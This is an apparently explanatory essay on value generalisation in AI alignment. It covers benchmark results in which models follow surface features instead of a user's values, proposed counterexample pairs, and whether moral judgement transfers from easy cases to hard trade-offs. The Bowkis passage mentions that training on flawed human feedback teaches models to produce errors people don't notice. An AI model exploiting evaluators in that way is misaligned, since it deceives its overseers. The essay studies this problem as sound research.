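Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and each did so significantly less than half of the time. Showing them 40 of the user's choices instead of a handful made practically no difference, which is unsurprising, since every example contained the same coincidence. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

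The benchmark tests prompting, not training. The user's choices are in the prompt, and the model's weights don't change. So the 30% figure reflects how already trained models interpret a set of choices. A model trained on the same choices might behave differently, but Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test this.

It is also debatable whether the models made a mistake. The user's choices fit "prefers formal language" and "wants to avoid harm" equally well, so the examples alone can't show which prediction is right. Human volunteers correctly predicted choices 91% of the time, but they were told which value the user preferred and didn't have to infer it from a list of choices. We therefore don't know how many people would also have relied on the surface feature.

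In follow-up experiments, when the researchers told the models to generalise from the user's underlying values, the rate rose only from 30% to 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features. But the models did well when the prompt stated which values the options expressed, so they seem to have understood the values but struggled to recognise which one lay behind the choices. A dataset that recorded people's reasons along with their choices might therefore avoid some of the problem.

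The rate also varied from value to value. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%, while fidelity, which covers keeping promises and telling the truth, had one of the lowest rates. If training has a similar effect, a dataset full of coincidences would weaken some values more than others, and so change how the model ranks them when they conflict.

The most direct remedy is to include easy pairs in which the surface feature favours the worse answer. Almost everyone would prefer a clumsy answer with the right drug dose to an elegant one with a fatal dose. In the example above, the clumsy answer might lead by five points of truth and trail by one of polish. The margin would be 2 × 5 − 1 = 9, so people would still be nearly unanimous, but a model that ranked answers only by polish would get the pair wrong. This works only for features that the developer has thought of. A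 fatal dose is also an extreme case, and getting it right doesn't show that a model would weigh truth against polish correctly when less is at stake.

### Trusting a transfer that nobody can mark

Some researchers think these problems are temporary, because language models learn a great deal about human values before any preference training begins. People often write about right and wrong, and a model has to learn what they care about to predict their writing. On this view, a few clear examples are enough to point the model to knowledge it already has. Judging an outcome is also usually easier than bringing it about. The mathematics experiments by Sun and colleagues support this, since evaluators transferred to hard problems better than generators did.

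The argument is a strong account of what models have learned. A current chatbot can explain why someone might lie to a dying parent and why someone else might refuse. But a model that has learned about human values has also learned what impresses raters, what sounds kind and what most people would say. Obvious comparisons can fit all of these at once, so this knowledge doesn't determine which one training will reinforce. The models in the Deep Value Benchmark could recognise a value when someone named it, but they still followed the formal language.

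*A central AI alignment problem* argues that a system's capabilities generalise better than its alignment with what people want. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* suggests that this is because training favours simple solutions, which helps a model keep acting intelligently in new situations much more than it helps the model keep acting in line with human values. According to this post, the main danger isn't that an AI will be confused about what its supervisors want.

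The claim that judging is easy is also weakest for hard trade-offs. It is easy to see that a cured patient is better than a dead one, but much harder to say whether a longer life in pain is better than a shorter one without pain. People hesitate over the judgement even when both outcomes are easy to bring about. The related suggestion that a cautious system could assume the worst whenever it is unsure is of little use when every option sacrifices something important.

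*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why confidence in transfer is difficult to justify. The paper is about AI systems that would do safety research on their successors, but its reasoning also applies to moral judgements. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria for success. Human judgement is reliable on some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. On others it is systematically flawed, so training on human feedback teaches a model to produce errors that people don't notice.

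One way round this is to train a model on a related task that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure whether it has carried over without being able to judge the original task. They also argue that a model's success at a task like writing is poor evidence that skills carry over, because people can judge writing well enough to train the model on it directly.

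As a partial answer, Clymer and colleagues proposed testing transfer on similar problems with known answers, much as engineers test aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. A method that carries judgements from easy to hard mathematics, and from simple to complicated programs, is more likely to work elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues' discussion of evidence suggests a limit to this approach. Ten successful tests that share an assumption provide much weaker evidence than ten independent ones, and tests with known answers all assume that a correct answer exists and that experts can recognise it.

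A hard mathematics problem often consists of many steps that are easy to check one by one, so an evaluator that has learned what a valid step looks like can follow a longer solution. Value conflicts lack an answer key, and they can also be hard without involving many steps. The mother with the job offer may know exactly how much she would earn and how many evenings she would lose, but checking those figures again won't help her weigh the money against the time.

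A valid step in a mathematical argument is valid however hard the problem is, whereas the weight of honesty may change from one situation to another. Taking a vote among many solutions works in mathematics partly because wrong answers tend to differ while right ones agree. If a model gives too little weight to a patient's autonomy, most of its answers will err in the same direction, so the majority answer will contain the same mistake.

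Sun and colleagues also used the answer key to choose the best version of a model, and Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times while developing them. A developer working on moral trade-offs couldn't do either. The closest experiment to a direct test of values in conflict is the one in which a single model's separate rankings of goals and harms helped to predict its choices between them, but there too the answers came from the model, not from people.

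Researchers could get closer to an answer by borrowing Kordi and colleagues' design and sorting value comparisons by how much people agree on them. They could train a model on pairs with 99% agreement and test it on pairs with 90%, 80% and 70%. If the model began to side with the minority as agreement fell, they would know roughly where the transfer fails. The test would not work on pairs that split people evenly, because either answer would agree with half of them.

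The researchers could extend the test by modelling one person's values, since many people answer consistently even on questions that divide the public. They could train the model on choices that person finds obvious, then check whether it predicts the person's consistent answers to the divisive questions. They would lack an answer to check against only on questions where the person wavers.
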